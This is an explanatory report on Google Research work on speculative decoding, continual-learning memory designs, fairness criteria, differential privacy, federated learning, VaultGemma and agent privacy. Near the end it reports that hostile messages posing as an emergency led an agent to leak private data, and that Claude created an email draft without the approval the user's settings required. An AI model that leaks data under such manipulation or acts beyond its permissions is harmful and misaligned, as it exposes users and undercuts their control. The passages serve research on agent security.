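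A benchmark also misses harms it was not designed to measure. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA for discriminatory speech, said publicly that it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed him the following month. The LaMDA paper had discussed the risk that people would treat the system as a person, but none of its ratings measured that risk.

The filtering that improved T5's benchmark scores included deleting every web page that contained a word from a blocklist. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the blocklist had disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups from C4. The benchmarks that the T5 researchers used to choose their data did not measure that loss. Finding it required studying the data itself, and measuring its effect on people would require evidence from actual use.

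### Speculative decoding: faster output with the same probabilities

When Google Brain moved to Google DeepMind in 2023, research on making models cheaper to run continued at Google Research. Its most widely used result is speculative decoding, which Leviathan, Kalman and Matias posted in November 2022 as *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* and presented at a conference in 2023. Yossi Matias now heads Google Research. A DeepMind team independently published nearly the same method in February 2023.

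A Transformer needs a full pass through the network to generate each token, but it can check existing text much faster because a single pass calculates its probabilities at every position. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model therefore drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together.

Let *q*(*x*) be the small model's probability for a token *x*, and *p*(*x*) the large model's. The small model draws a token from *q*, and the system accepts it with probability

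min(1, *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

If the system rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)), which includes only the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability. Suppose the next word can only be "tea", "coffee" or "water".

| Token | Small model, *q* | Large model, *p* | Chance of acceptance | Output from accepted drafts | Output from replacements | Total |
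|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The totals match the large model's probabilities exactly, and they do so for any *p* and *q*. An accepted draft produces *x* with probability *q*(*x*) × min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), which equals min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)). A rejection happens with probability 1 − Σ min(*p*, *q*). Because the large model's probabilities add up to one, this is the same number as Σ max(0, *p* − *q*), the total by which the replacement distribution is divided. The two cancel, so replacements add max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)). The sum of the two parts is

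min(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) + max(0, *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*)

The gain depends on how often the system accepts a draft. Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and the system accepts each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Each pass of the large model also yields one token of its own, either a replacement or, if all four drafts survive, the next token. The expected number of tokens per pass is therefore

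1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

At an average of 3.36 tokens per round, a text of 100 tokens needs about 30 passes of the large model instead of 100. If each of the four drafting steps takes 5 percent as long as a large-model pass, a round takes 1.2 times as long as one pass, and the speed-up is 3.36 / 1.2, or 2.8. If the system accepts only half the drafts, the speed-up is 1.6.

In the original tests, a small model with 77 million parameters drafted for the 11-billion-parameter T5. Translation ran 2.6 times as fast with random sampling, and 3.4 times as fast when the model always chose its most probable token. Google Research has since refined the method. Matias (2026), in *A New Era of Discovery*, described block verification, which judges the drafted tokens together, and tree-structured drafting, which explores several continuations at once. He credited them with the current speed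 of Gemini 3.5 Flash, "with no loss in quality". He gave no measurements, but the proof supports the claim about quality for the basic rule. The proof also means that safety tests of the large model still apply to the faster version, provided the software follows the rule exactly.

### Titans, Nested Learning and the sleep framework

A second line of work at Google Research concerns memory. A trained Transformer can use what is in its current context but retains none of it afterward, and training it further on new material risks catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni have worked on both problems in three connected projects.

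The first is a network design. In Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, attention handles only a recent stretch of text, while a small neural network stores the more distant past in its own parameters. That network keeps learning as the text comes in. For each token *x*ₜ the computer measures how badly the memory *M* predicts the token's value from its key, and changes *M* in proportion to the error:

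*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ, where *S*ₜ = *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ − *θ*ₜ∇ℓ(*M*ₜ₋₁; *x*ₜ)

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token is unexpected, so the memory mostly stores unexpected tokens. The term *η*ₜ*S*ₜ₋₁ carries part of the last change forward, which helps the memory also store the text that follows them. A separate decay gradually removes old material. Behrouz and colleagues reported that Titans beat recurrent models across their tests, matched Transformers that could use the whole context, and worked on texts of more than two million tokens.

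In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) tried to reproduce the design at Sapienza University of Rome. Google had published no code and its paper left several choices open, so they built a small version of their own. Adding the memory raised one ranking score in a film recommendation test from 0.34 to 0.44, but the full model still fell slightly short of an older system's 0.45. Its forecasts of electrical transformer temperatures were better than two rivals' but less accurate than those in Google's paper. When they froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new text, performance stayed flat for 50 rounds and then slowly declined, which counts against the idea that the memory can learn usefully on its own. Because their models were small, this is a partial reproduction, and it leaves the two-million-token claim untested. *On Memory* (2025) compares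 memory designs for models that predict how a scene develops. In that comparison, Titans did well on some measures over long periods but reconstructed images less accurately than a recurrent rival.

*Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) extended the idea to the whole model by treating a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In the test model, Hope, some blocks update often and hold recent information, while others change rarely and keep what is stable. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000. Charts reproduced in The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* compare the models on perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better. With 1.3 billion parameters, Hope scored about 13, against about 14 for Titans and 20 for a Transformer. Hope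 clearly outperformed the Transformer, but Titans had already achieved most of that improvement.

Google made a much larger claim for the method. Matias (2025) wrote in *Google Research 2025* that it "solves the problem of catastrophic forgetting". Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results did not resolve the problem. Behrouz's next paper also contradicts Matias. It describes Hope as only postponing forgetting, because the model must still fit new knowledge into the same number of parameters.

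The sleep framework, which Google Research wrote with Farnoosh Hashemi of Cornell University, is meant to remove that limit. In the design by Behrouz and colleagues, the model alternates between a wake phase, when it takes in new text, and a sleep phase, when it does not. During sleep, the system first activates a small set of unused parameters in a slower block. It trains only these parameters, so that the enlarged model behaves as it did before the change, and then clears the temporary parameters in the faster block. In a second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes its own practice texts, partly by mixing in randomly chosen experts. The system selects the most useful texts, fine-tunes a copy of the model on each, and rewards those that improve its performance.

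| Test | Starting model (%) | Best rival (%) | Sleep (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 73.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 68.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| Questions on facts from one passage | 31.9 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| Questions on facts from 200 passages | 31.9 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| Abstract puzzles, 8 tasks | 0 | 72.5 | 80 |

Most of the gains over the best rival are small. An AIME year has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the lead in either year. The puzzle result comes from the eight tasks left after the researchers removed those that models could not solve under standard settings. The results on forgetting are more persuasive. The model had to learn to translate two languages it had not seen in training, one after the other. Ordinary prompting lost most of its gains when the second language was added, while the version with three stages of consolidation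 nearly matched the scores it had reached on each language alone.

Search Engine Journal reported in *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* that nobody outside the team had replicated the sleep results by November 2026, and that Google had not disclosed the computing cost of a sleep cycle or any plan to use the method in a product. Two related papers are easy to mistake for replications. *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Lee, McLeish and colleagues, has the same title but tests a different method, and *VisionHOPE* (2026) applies the ideas of Nested Learning to images.

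Continual learning would also complicate safety testing. Goodhart pointed out that companies trust a model partly because its parameters stay fixed, and that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. Developers now test a model before release and can assume its parameters will be the same a month later. If the model sleeps, they would have to repeat the tests after each sleep cycle.

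## Fairness and privacy as mathematical guarantees

A safety test covers only the model that researchers tested, while a proof can cover many more. The proof for speculative decoding, for example, holds for any pair of models. Google researchers have also looked for such guarantees about how a model's decisions may differ between groups of people and how much a model can reveal about the people whose data it was trained on.

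### Three fairness criteria

Consider a bank that uses a model to approve loans. Let *A* be the applicant's group, *Y* the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not) and *Ŷ* the model's decision (1 for approval). Removing *A* from the model's data doesn't ensure fairness, because other details, such as an address, often reveal the group. Researchers therefore compare the decisions themselves across groups, mainly by three criteria:

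- Demographic parity means that the model approves the same share of each group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1).
- Equalised odds means that the approval rate is the same in each group among people who would repay, and also among people who would default: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*) for both values of *y*.
- Equality of opportunity keeps only the half of that condition that concerns people who would repay, *y* = 1.

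Demographic parity is the oldest of the three. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the other two to replace it, because a bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving the best applicants in one group and random applicants in the other. Also, if one group repays more often, even a model that predicted every outcome correctly would violate demographic parity. Moritz Hardt worked at Google, Eric Price at the University of Texas at Austin and Nathan Srebro at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

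### An example with 200 applicants

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and the model sorts them into three bands.

| Band | Chance of repaying | Group A: applicants (would repay) | Group B: applicants (would repay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 60 (54) | 20 (18) |
| Middle | 60% | 25 (15) | 35 (21) |
| Low | 20% | 15 (3) | 45 (9) |
| Total | | 100 (72) | 100 (48) |

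A repaid loan earns the bank one unit and a default costs it two, so lending is profitable only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. To maximize profit, the bank approves only the high band. It then lends to 54 of the 72 people in group A who would repay, or 75 percent, but to only 18 of the 48 in group B, or 37.5 percent.

To meet equality of opportunity without changing its loans to group A, the bank must also approve 75 percent of the people in group B who would repay, which is 36 people. It approves everyone in the high band and 30 of the 35 people in the middle band, chosen by lottery. Demographic parity requires 60 loans in group B, so the bank approves everyone in the upper two bands and five people from the low band.

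| Rule for group B | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted | Approved among those who would repay | Profit from both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off as group A | 20 | 18 | 2 | 37.5% | 56 |
| Equality of opportunity | 50 | 36 | 14 | 75% | 50 |
| Demographic parity | 60 | 40 | 20 | 83% | 42 |

Equality of opportunity still allows approval rates to differ among people who would default. The bank approves 6 of 28 in group A (21 percent) and 14 of 52 in group B (27 percent). Equalised odds would require these rates to match too. Because the score is worse at separating repayers from defaulters in group B, the bank would have to use it less accurately in group A.

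### Adjusting a finished model

Without retraining the model, Hardt and his co-authors chose a separate cut-off on its score for each group. For every possible cut-off, the bank calculates the approval rate among people who would repay and the approval rate among people who would default. To achieve equality of opportunity, it picks the approval rate for people who would repay that costs it least overall, and sets each group's cut-off to produce that rate. Equalised odds usually needs two cut-offs per group. Applicants above the upper one always get a loan, and those between the two get one with a fixed probability.

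The procedure needs only the score, the group and past outcomes. Hardt and colleagues proved that if the score is the best possible prediction from the available data, the adjusted decisions are the best any model could make while meeting the criterion. A score close to the best possible gives decisions close to the best. But ordinary scores may be far from the best possible, and Srebro and three other colleagues showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) that adjusting decisions after training can then do much worse than building the criterion into training.

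The 2016 paper tested the method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, grouped by race as Asian, white, Hispanic and black. It counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. It assumed a lender that breaks even when 82 percent of borrowers don't default, which means one bad loan cancels the gain from about 4.6 good ones.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
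|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With the same cut-off for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Demographic parity reversed the difference. Equality of opportunity removed the difference and reduced profit by 7.2 percent, less than a quarter of the loss under demographic parity. Equalised odds cost more than equality of opportunity because the score was most accurate for white people, and the lender had to reduce its accuracy for every group to that of the group the score predicted worst.

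Hardt's team saw this cost as an incentive. When a lender predicts poorly for a small group under a single cut-off, qualified people in that group lose out. Under equality of opportunity, the lender loses money instead, and can reduce its losses by collecting better data.

The profit figures come from a calculation on old data, and no lender tried the rules. The data showed defaults on any account for everyone with a credit record, whereas a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An American bank also could not adopt the method as described, because US credit rules bar lenders from considering race in lending decisions.

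### Why no score can meet every criterion

In the 200-applicant example, the score is calibrated, so a person in the high band has a 90 percent chance of repaying in either group. The approval rates among people who would repay still differ by a factor of two. Two papers from outside Google showed in 2016 that a conflict of this kind is unavoidable whenever the groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect.

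Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved it for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let *p* be the share of a group that repays, *r* the average score of those who repay and *d* the average score of those who default. In a calibrated score, a group's average score equals *p*, so

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *d* = *p*, which rearranges to *d* × (1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *r*

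Suppose *r* and *d* are also the same in both groups, which is the equivalent of equalised odds for a score. The right-hand side is then the same for both groups, but (1 − *p*) / *p* is not. The equation can hold for both groups only if *d* = 0 and *r* = 1, which means the score predicts every outcome perfectly. In the example, *r* is 0.81 for group A and 0.64 for group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University derived the matching result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Let *t* be the approval rate among people who would repay, *f* the approval rate among people who would default, and *v* the share of approved people who repay. Approved repayers make up *p* × *t* of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − *v*) / *v* approved defaulters. Dividing by the share who default gives

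*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

If a classifier has the same precision and true positive rate for two groups but the groups have different base rates, its false positive rates must differ. With precision at 90 percent and the true positive rate at 75 percent, the false positive rate is 21 percent for group A and 8 percent for group B.

Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that 45 percent of black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled higher-risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company that made the score, replied that the score predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. The two claims are compatible because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between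 the groups.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from these theorems. Geoff Pleiss, Raghavan, Kleinberg and two colleagues relaxed the conditions in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). They found that a calibrated score can also equalise one kind of error, but only by discarding the model's predictions for some randomly chosen people. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel rejected equal error rates as a goal in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). They argued that a group's error rates depend on how many of its members lie near the cut-off, so the rates can differ even when the bank treats any two people with the same risk alike. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended the use of error rates in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that a score's accuracy bears on what to believe about a person, while fairness concerns how to treat that person.

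The theorems are proven, so the disagreement is about which criterion to give up. Corbett-Davies and Goel have the stronger case when the score is accurate and the data are sound. Their case weakens when the data reflect unequal treatment, because the score can be calibrated to a biased record. For example, if police arrest people from one group more often for the same conduct, a model trained on arrests would correctly predict those unequal arrests.

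### MinDiff: a penalty during training

Google's main tool for building a fairness criterion into training is MinDiff, which Flavien Prost, Alex Beutel and colleagues described in *Toward a Better Trade-off Between Performance and Fairness with Kernel-based Distribution Matching* (2019). A typical use is a classifier for abusive comments that gives harmless comments higher scores when they mention a particular religion. MinDiff takes two sets of harmless comments, one that mentions the religion and one that doesn't, and adds a penalty for the difference between their scores:

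total loss = prediction error + *λ* × difference

To measure the difference, the researchers use a function *k* that is close to 1 for two similar scores and close to 0 for two very different ones. If *a* and *a*′ are scores from the first set and *b* and *b*′ scores from the second, the difference is

average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*)

When the two sets have the same distribution of scores, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. When the two sets' scores are far apart, the last average shrinks and the penalty grows. The number *λ* sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce the gap.

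MinDiff needs group labels for only some of the training examples and none once the classifier is in use, so it avoids separate cut-offs for people in different groups. Google released the code in 2020 and said it had applied the method to several of its own content moderation classifiers. MinDiff gives no guarantee, because training reduces the gap between groups on the examples it uses, and developers have to test whether that reduction carries over to new comments.

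### Lending decisions that change the applicants

All of these methods treat the population as fixed, but repaying a loan improves a borrower's credit record and defaulting damages it. In the 200-applicant example, a third of the loans to group B under demographic parity end in default, compared with a tenth under the single cut-off. Lydia Liu, Hardt and three colleagues at Berkeley showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) that both demographic parity and equality of opportunity can lower the average credit score of the group they are meant to help.

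Alexander D'Amour, Hansa Srinivasan and four Google colleagues extended that analysis from one round of loans to many in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020). Their simulated bank lent repeatedly to two groups whose scores rose after a repayment and fell after a default. In one version, the bank met equality of opportunity in every round, but over the whole simulation, approval rates among people who would repay differed between the groups.

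In the first year of a made-up example, the bank approves 50 percent of the people in each group who would repay, and in the second year it approves 90 percent. Group A has 20 such applicants in the first year and 80 in the second, so the bank approves 10 + 72 = 82 of 100. Group B has 80 and then 20, so the bank approves 40 + 18 = 58 of 100. The criterion holds in each year but fails over the two years combined.

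The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often, because its rules for how scores change are assumptions. In practice, it shows that a bank needs to choose a time span as well as a criterion.

### Choosing the criterion

The 2016 paper also proves a limit of its own method, using two situations. In the first, the best score uses a feature that is only a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, the best score uses income, which directly affects repayment but happens to differ by race. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but Hardt and colleagues constructed the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations. No test that uses only those three quantities can distinguish the situations, and this includes all three criteria.

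The researchers therefore described their criteria as ways to find and measure possible problems, not as proof that a model is fair. A bank that meets equality of opportunity has a guarantee about only one rate. Whether that rate is the right one depends on what caused the difference, how reliable the recorded outcomes are, and a moral judgement on which people in different countries disagree.

### Differential privacy: what ε = 2 means

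Privacy has a more settled definition. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a disease. Anyone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the last. If the hospital adds a random number to the count, that calculation no longer gives a certain answer. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith turned this idea into differential privacy in 2006. A randomised computation *M* has (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of results *S*,

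P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + *δ*

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^*ε*, plus a small allowance *δ*. For *ε* = 2 the factor is about 7.4, so a result that has a 1 percent chance without a person's record can have at most about a 7.4 percent chance with it, plus *δ*.

The same factor limits how much an attacker can learn about whether a record was in the data. The table leaves out *δ* and gives the worst case.

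| Attacker's belief beforehand | Highest belief afterwards, *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 2 | *ε* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 6.9% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 45.1% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 88.1% | 99.97% |

An *ε* of 2 allows an attacker to learn a lot in principle, and an *ε* of 8 rules out very little. Real attacks usually learn much less than the bound allows, but the guarantee does not rule out stronger attacks within that bound.

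### DP-SGD: clip, add noise, count

Training a neural network involves thousands of steps, and each one uses personal data again. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Martín Abadi and six colleagues, most of them at Google, set out the method that researchers still use, known as DP-SGD. One training step works as follows:

1. The computer draws a random batch of examples, each with the same small probability.
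2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, meaning the list of changes to the parameters that would reduce the error on that example.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry with standard deviation *σ* × *C*, divides by the batch size and updates the parameters.

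Clipping limits how far any one example can move the model, and the noise hides a movement of that size. Adding up each step's *ε* gives a huge total for the privacy lost over training, so Abadi's team developed a more exact method of counting it, the moments accountant. In one of their examples, with 10,000 steps and 1 percent of the data in each batch, the best earlier method gave an *ε* of 9.34 and the moments accountant gave 1.26 for the same training run.

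On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, an ordinary network classified 98.3 percent of the images correctly. With *δ* at one in 100,000, the private version reached 97 percent at *ε* = 8, 95 percent at *ε* = 2 and 90 percent at *ε* = 0.5.

DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that it widened the accuracy gap between white and black faces in a gender classification model. Clipping and noise affect unusual examples most, and members of a small group are unusual in the data. A stronger privacy guarantee can therefore make a model less fair by the criteria described above.

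### Federated learning in Gboard

Google also tried to avoid collecting the data at all. In federated learning, which Brendan McMahan and four Google colleagues introduced in 2016, a server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains the model briefly on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to phones with more data, and sends out the new model. In 2017 Google began testing the method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, where models suggest the next word. Google researchers found in 2018 that a model trained this way predicted words better than one trained on a server, because the phones' text was closer to what people type.

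A change in parameters can still reveal something about the text behind it. Google addresses this with secure aggregation, in which pairs of phones agree on random numbers that cancel out. For example, one phone adds 37 to its value and another subtracts 37 from its own. The server cannot interpret either value, but their sum is correct.

Neither technique stops the finished model from memorising a phrase, a risk that differential privacy limits. But the privacy accounting for DP-SGD assumes that each person enters a batch at random, whereas phones take part only when they are idle and charging. Google therefore switched to DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random selection and adds noise that partly cancels out from one round to the next. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), Zheng Xu and colleagues reported that all of Gboard's neural models for next-word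 prediction now had differential privacy guarantees. Two of the more than 20 models also used secure aggregation.

The guarantees use another unit, *ρ*, with values between 0.2 and 2. By a standard formula, that corresponds to an *ε* of roughly 4.5 to 16 when *δ* is one in ten billion. The bound is extremely weak at the upper end, but it covers everything a person's phone contributes, which is much more than a single sentence.

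Outsiders cannot check from a phone whether Google's servers follow the algorithm. Google has partly addressed this by publishing Parfait, a collection of its privacy code for businesses and open-source projects. Matias wrote that Parfait had supported Google's use of federated learning and analytics in products from Gboard to Google Maps, and that Google released such tools so that others could verify them. People can check the published code for errors in the method, but they also need evidence that the servers run the same code.

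### VaultGemma

Gboard's models are small, but in September 2025 Google Research and Google DeepMind released a language model with one billion parameters, trained entirely with differential privacy. Developers more often apply DP-SGD only during fine-tuning, which does not address what the model has already memorised from its main training text. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on the model, describes training on 13 trillion tokens, mostly in English, with an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

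Much of the computation was needed because of the batch size. The team set *σ* to 0.614, and the model has about a billion parameters, so the noise added in one step has a length of about 0.614 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,400 times *C*, the maximum gradient length. Divided by a batch of 1,000 examples, the noise would be 19 times *C*. The team used an average of 517,989 examples per batch, which reduces the noise to about 4 percent of *C*. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. The researchers shortened each example to 1,024 tokens to make the large batches practical.

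The resulting model is much weaker than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 for comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
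| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma team concluded that private training now produces models about as good as those ordinary training produced five years earlier, though VaultGemma scores clearly below that level on the HellaSwag benchmark. Privacy explains only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also uses the older data and methods of Gemma 2.

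The largest loss is in general knowledge. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in free text, measured by the share of a model's claims that a reference source supports. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2 percent, compared with 51.9 percent for Gemma 3 and 27.7 percent for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 percent, barely above GPT-2's 39.1. A plausible reason is that many facts appear in only a few documents, and DP-SGD limits what a model can learn from a few documents, whether that information is private or public.

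To test for memorisation, the team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model sometimes did. With zero cases in a million, the true rate is probably below about three in a million for text like the samples. This supports the guarantee in practice, although it tests only one kind of attack.

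### Facts that appear in many records

VaultGemma's guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person or document. The software packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It could also draw the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each repetition counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

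For *k* repeated records, the bound grows from *e*^*ε* to *e*^(*kε*). When *ε* is 2, the bound is 7.4 for a text that appears once, 55 for one that appears twice, and 1.2 million for one that appears seven times, which protects nothing. The same applies to a home address that appears on many web pages. The bound is meant to loosen with repetition, since a model has to learn what many records have in common, but it does not separate a widely repeated secret from common knowledge.

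Researchers usually advise keeping *δ* well below one divided by the number of records. VaultGemma's thirteen trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so its *δ* is slightly above that fraction. This is less serious with DP-SGD, because its protection weakens gradually. The same training also satisfies a smaller *δ* with an *ε* somewhat above 2.

Hannah Brown, Katherine Lee and three colleagues argued in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that no choice of record solves the problem for language. People share secrets with friends, who repeat them in their own messages, so one person's private information ends up in other people's data. Whether repeating it is a breach depends on who told whom, and in what setting. The researchers concluded that developers should train language models on text intended for the public.

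### AI agents and the limits of the guarantee

The question of where information should be shared arises more directly with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with access to email, files or a browser. An agent that books a medical appointment has to tell the clinic about the user's symptoms but should not tell the user's employer. Differential privacy offers little help because the agent works with one person's records and has to pass some of them on unaltered.

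On 5 October 2026 Google Research published a post, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security: A Contextual Angle*. A Google technical report with the same title has 66 authors from Google and elsewhere, including the first author, Bagdasaryan (now spelled Bagdasarian), and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. The word "contextual" refers to her theory of contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. The same sentence can therefore be proper in one message and a breach in another. *Capable but Careless* (2026) applies the theory to agents that operate a computer. Google Research has a team for this work, according to *Contextual Integrity for AI Agents*, a page from the data protection conference CPDP.

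In *AirGapAgent* (2024), Bagdasarian and Google colleagues showed that hostile messages could get an agent to reveal private data by describing a made-up situation, such as an emergency. Under this attack, an agent built on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 45 percent of the user's private data, down from 94 percent. The agent protected 97 percent when a separate model, which never saw the message, selected in advance only the data the task required.

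Asking a model to apply social norms is also unreliable because it misses the preferences of individual users, as Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, a study with Google co-authors. Giving the model a user's earlier decisions as examples led to reasoning that was inconsistent and hard to inspect.

Contextual Agent Security, a design by Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai, checks each action an agent proposes against the user's intent and a set of plain-language rules before the action runs. Google Cloud now uses it in its platform for business agents, according to *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, a notice from UMass Amherst, where Bagdasarian teaches.

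Such checks can fail in ways that a proof would rule out. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that, in a test, Anthropic's Claude created an email draft without asking, although the user's settings required approval. The researchers reproduced the fault at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. They also reviewed 21 permission systems from the research literature. Agents receive instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a system cannot cleanly separate what it should obey from what it should only read. Six of the 21 papers named no threat model, a statement of who might attack and what they could do, without which it is unclear what a proof would have to show.

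## Model cards, internal audits and stress tests

If a developer does not specify a threat model, users have to guess where a system is safe. People who adopt any kind of model face a similar problem, because they need to know what its developers built it for, what they tested and where it fails. Google researchers have proposed standard documents and an audit procedure to provide this information, and have studied how reliably a good test score predicts a model's later behaviour.

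### The nine fields of a model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model. They wrote two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, whose departures two years later caused a public dispute. The ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto.

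| Field | Contents | Smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, convolutional network |
| Intended use | Purposes, users, uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect results | Tested for gender and age; race, skin type, camera and lighting also relevant |
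| Metrics | Measures, cut-offs, uncertainty | Four error rates with 95 percent confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing them | Test portion of CelebA, a set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can give them | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
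| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No data on race or skin type; only two genders |

The researchers let companies withhold details of proprietary training data, as long as they described how the data was distributed across groups. This made model cards easier for companies to accept, but it also allows them to leave out much of what an outsider would need to explain a fault in the model.

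### Why results are split by group

An average can hide a failure that affects only some people. Suppose a face detector makes 2 errors per 100 younger women, 10 per 100 older women, 10 per 100 younger men and 2 per 100 older men. If the groups are the same size, the error rate is 6 percent for women, men, younger people and older people. Only splitting the results by both age and gender shows that the detector fails on older women and younger men five times as often as on everyone else.

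Mitchell and colleagues took this argument from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who wrote about a lawsuit that Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women brought against General Motors. The court rejected their discrimination claim in 1976 because the company hired both women and Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were male factory workers.

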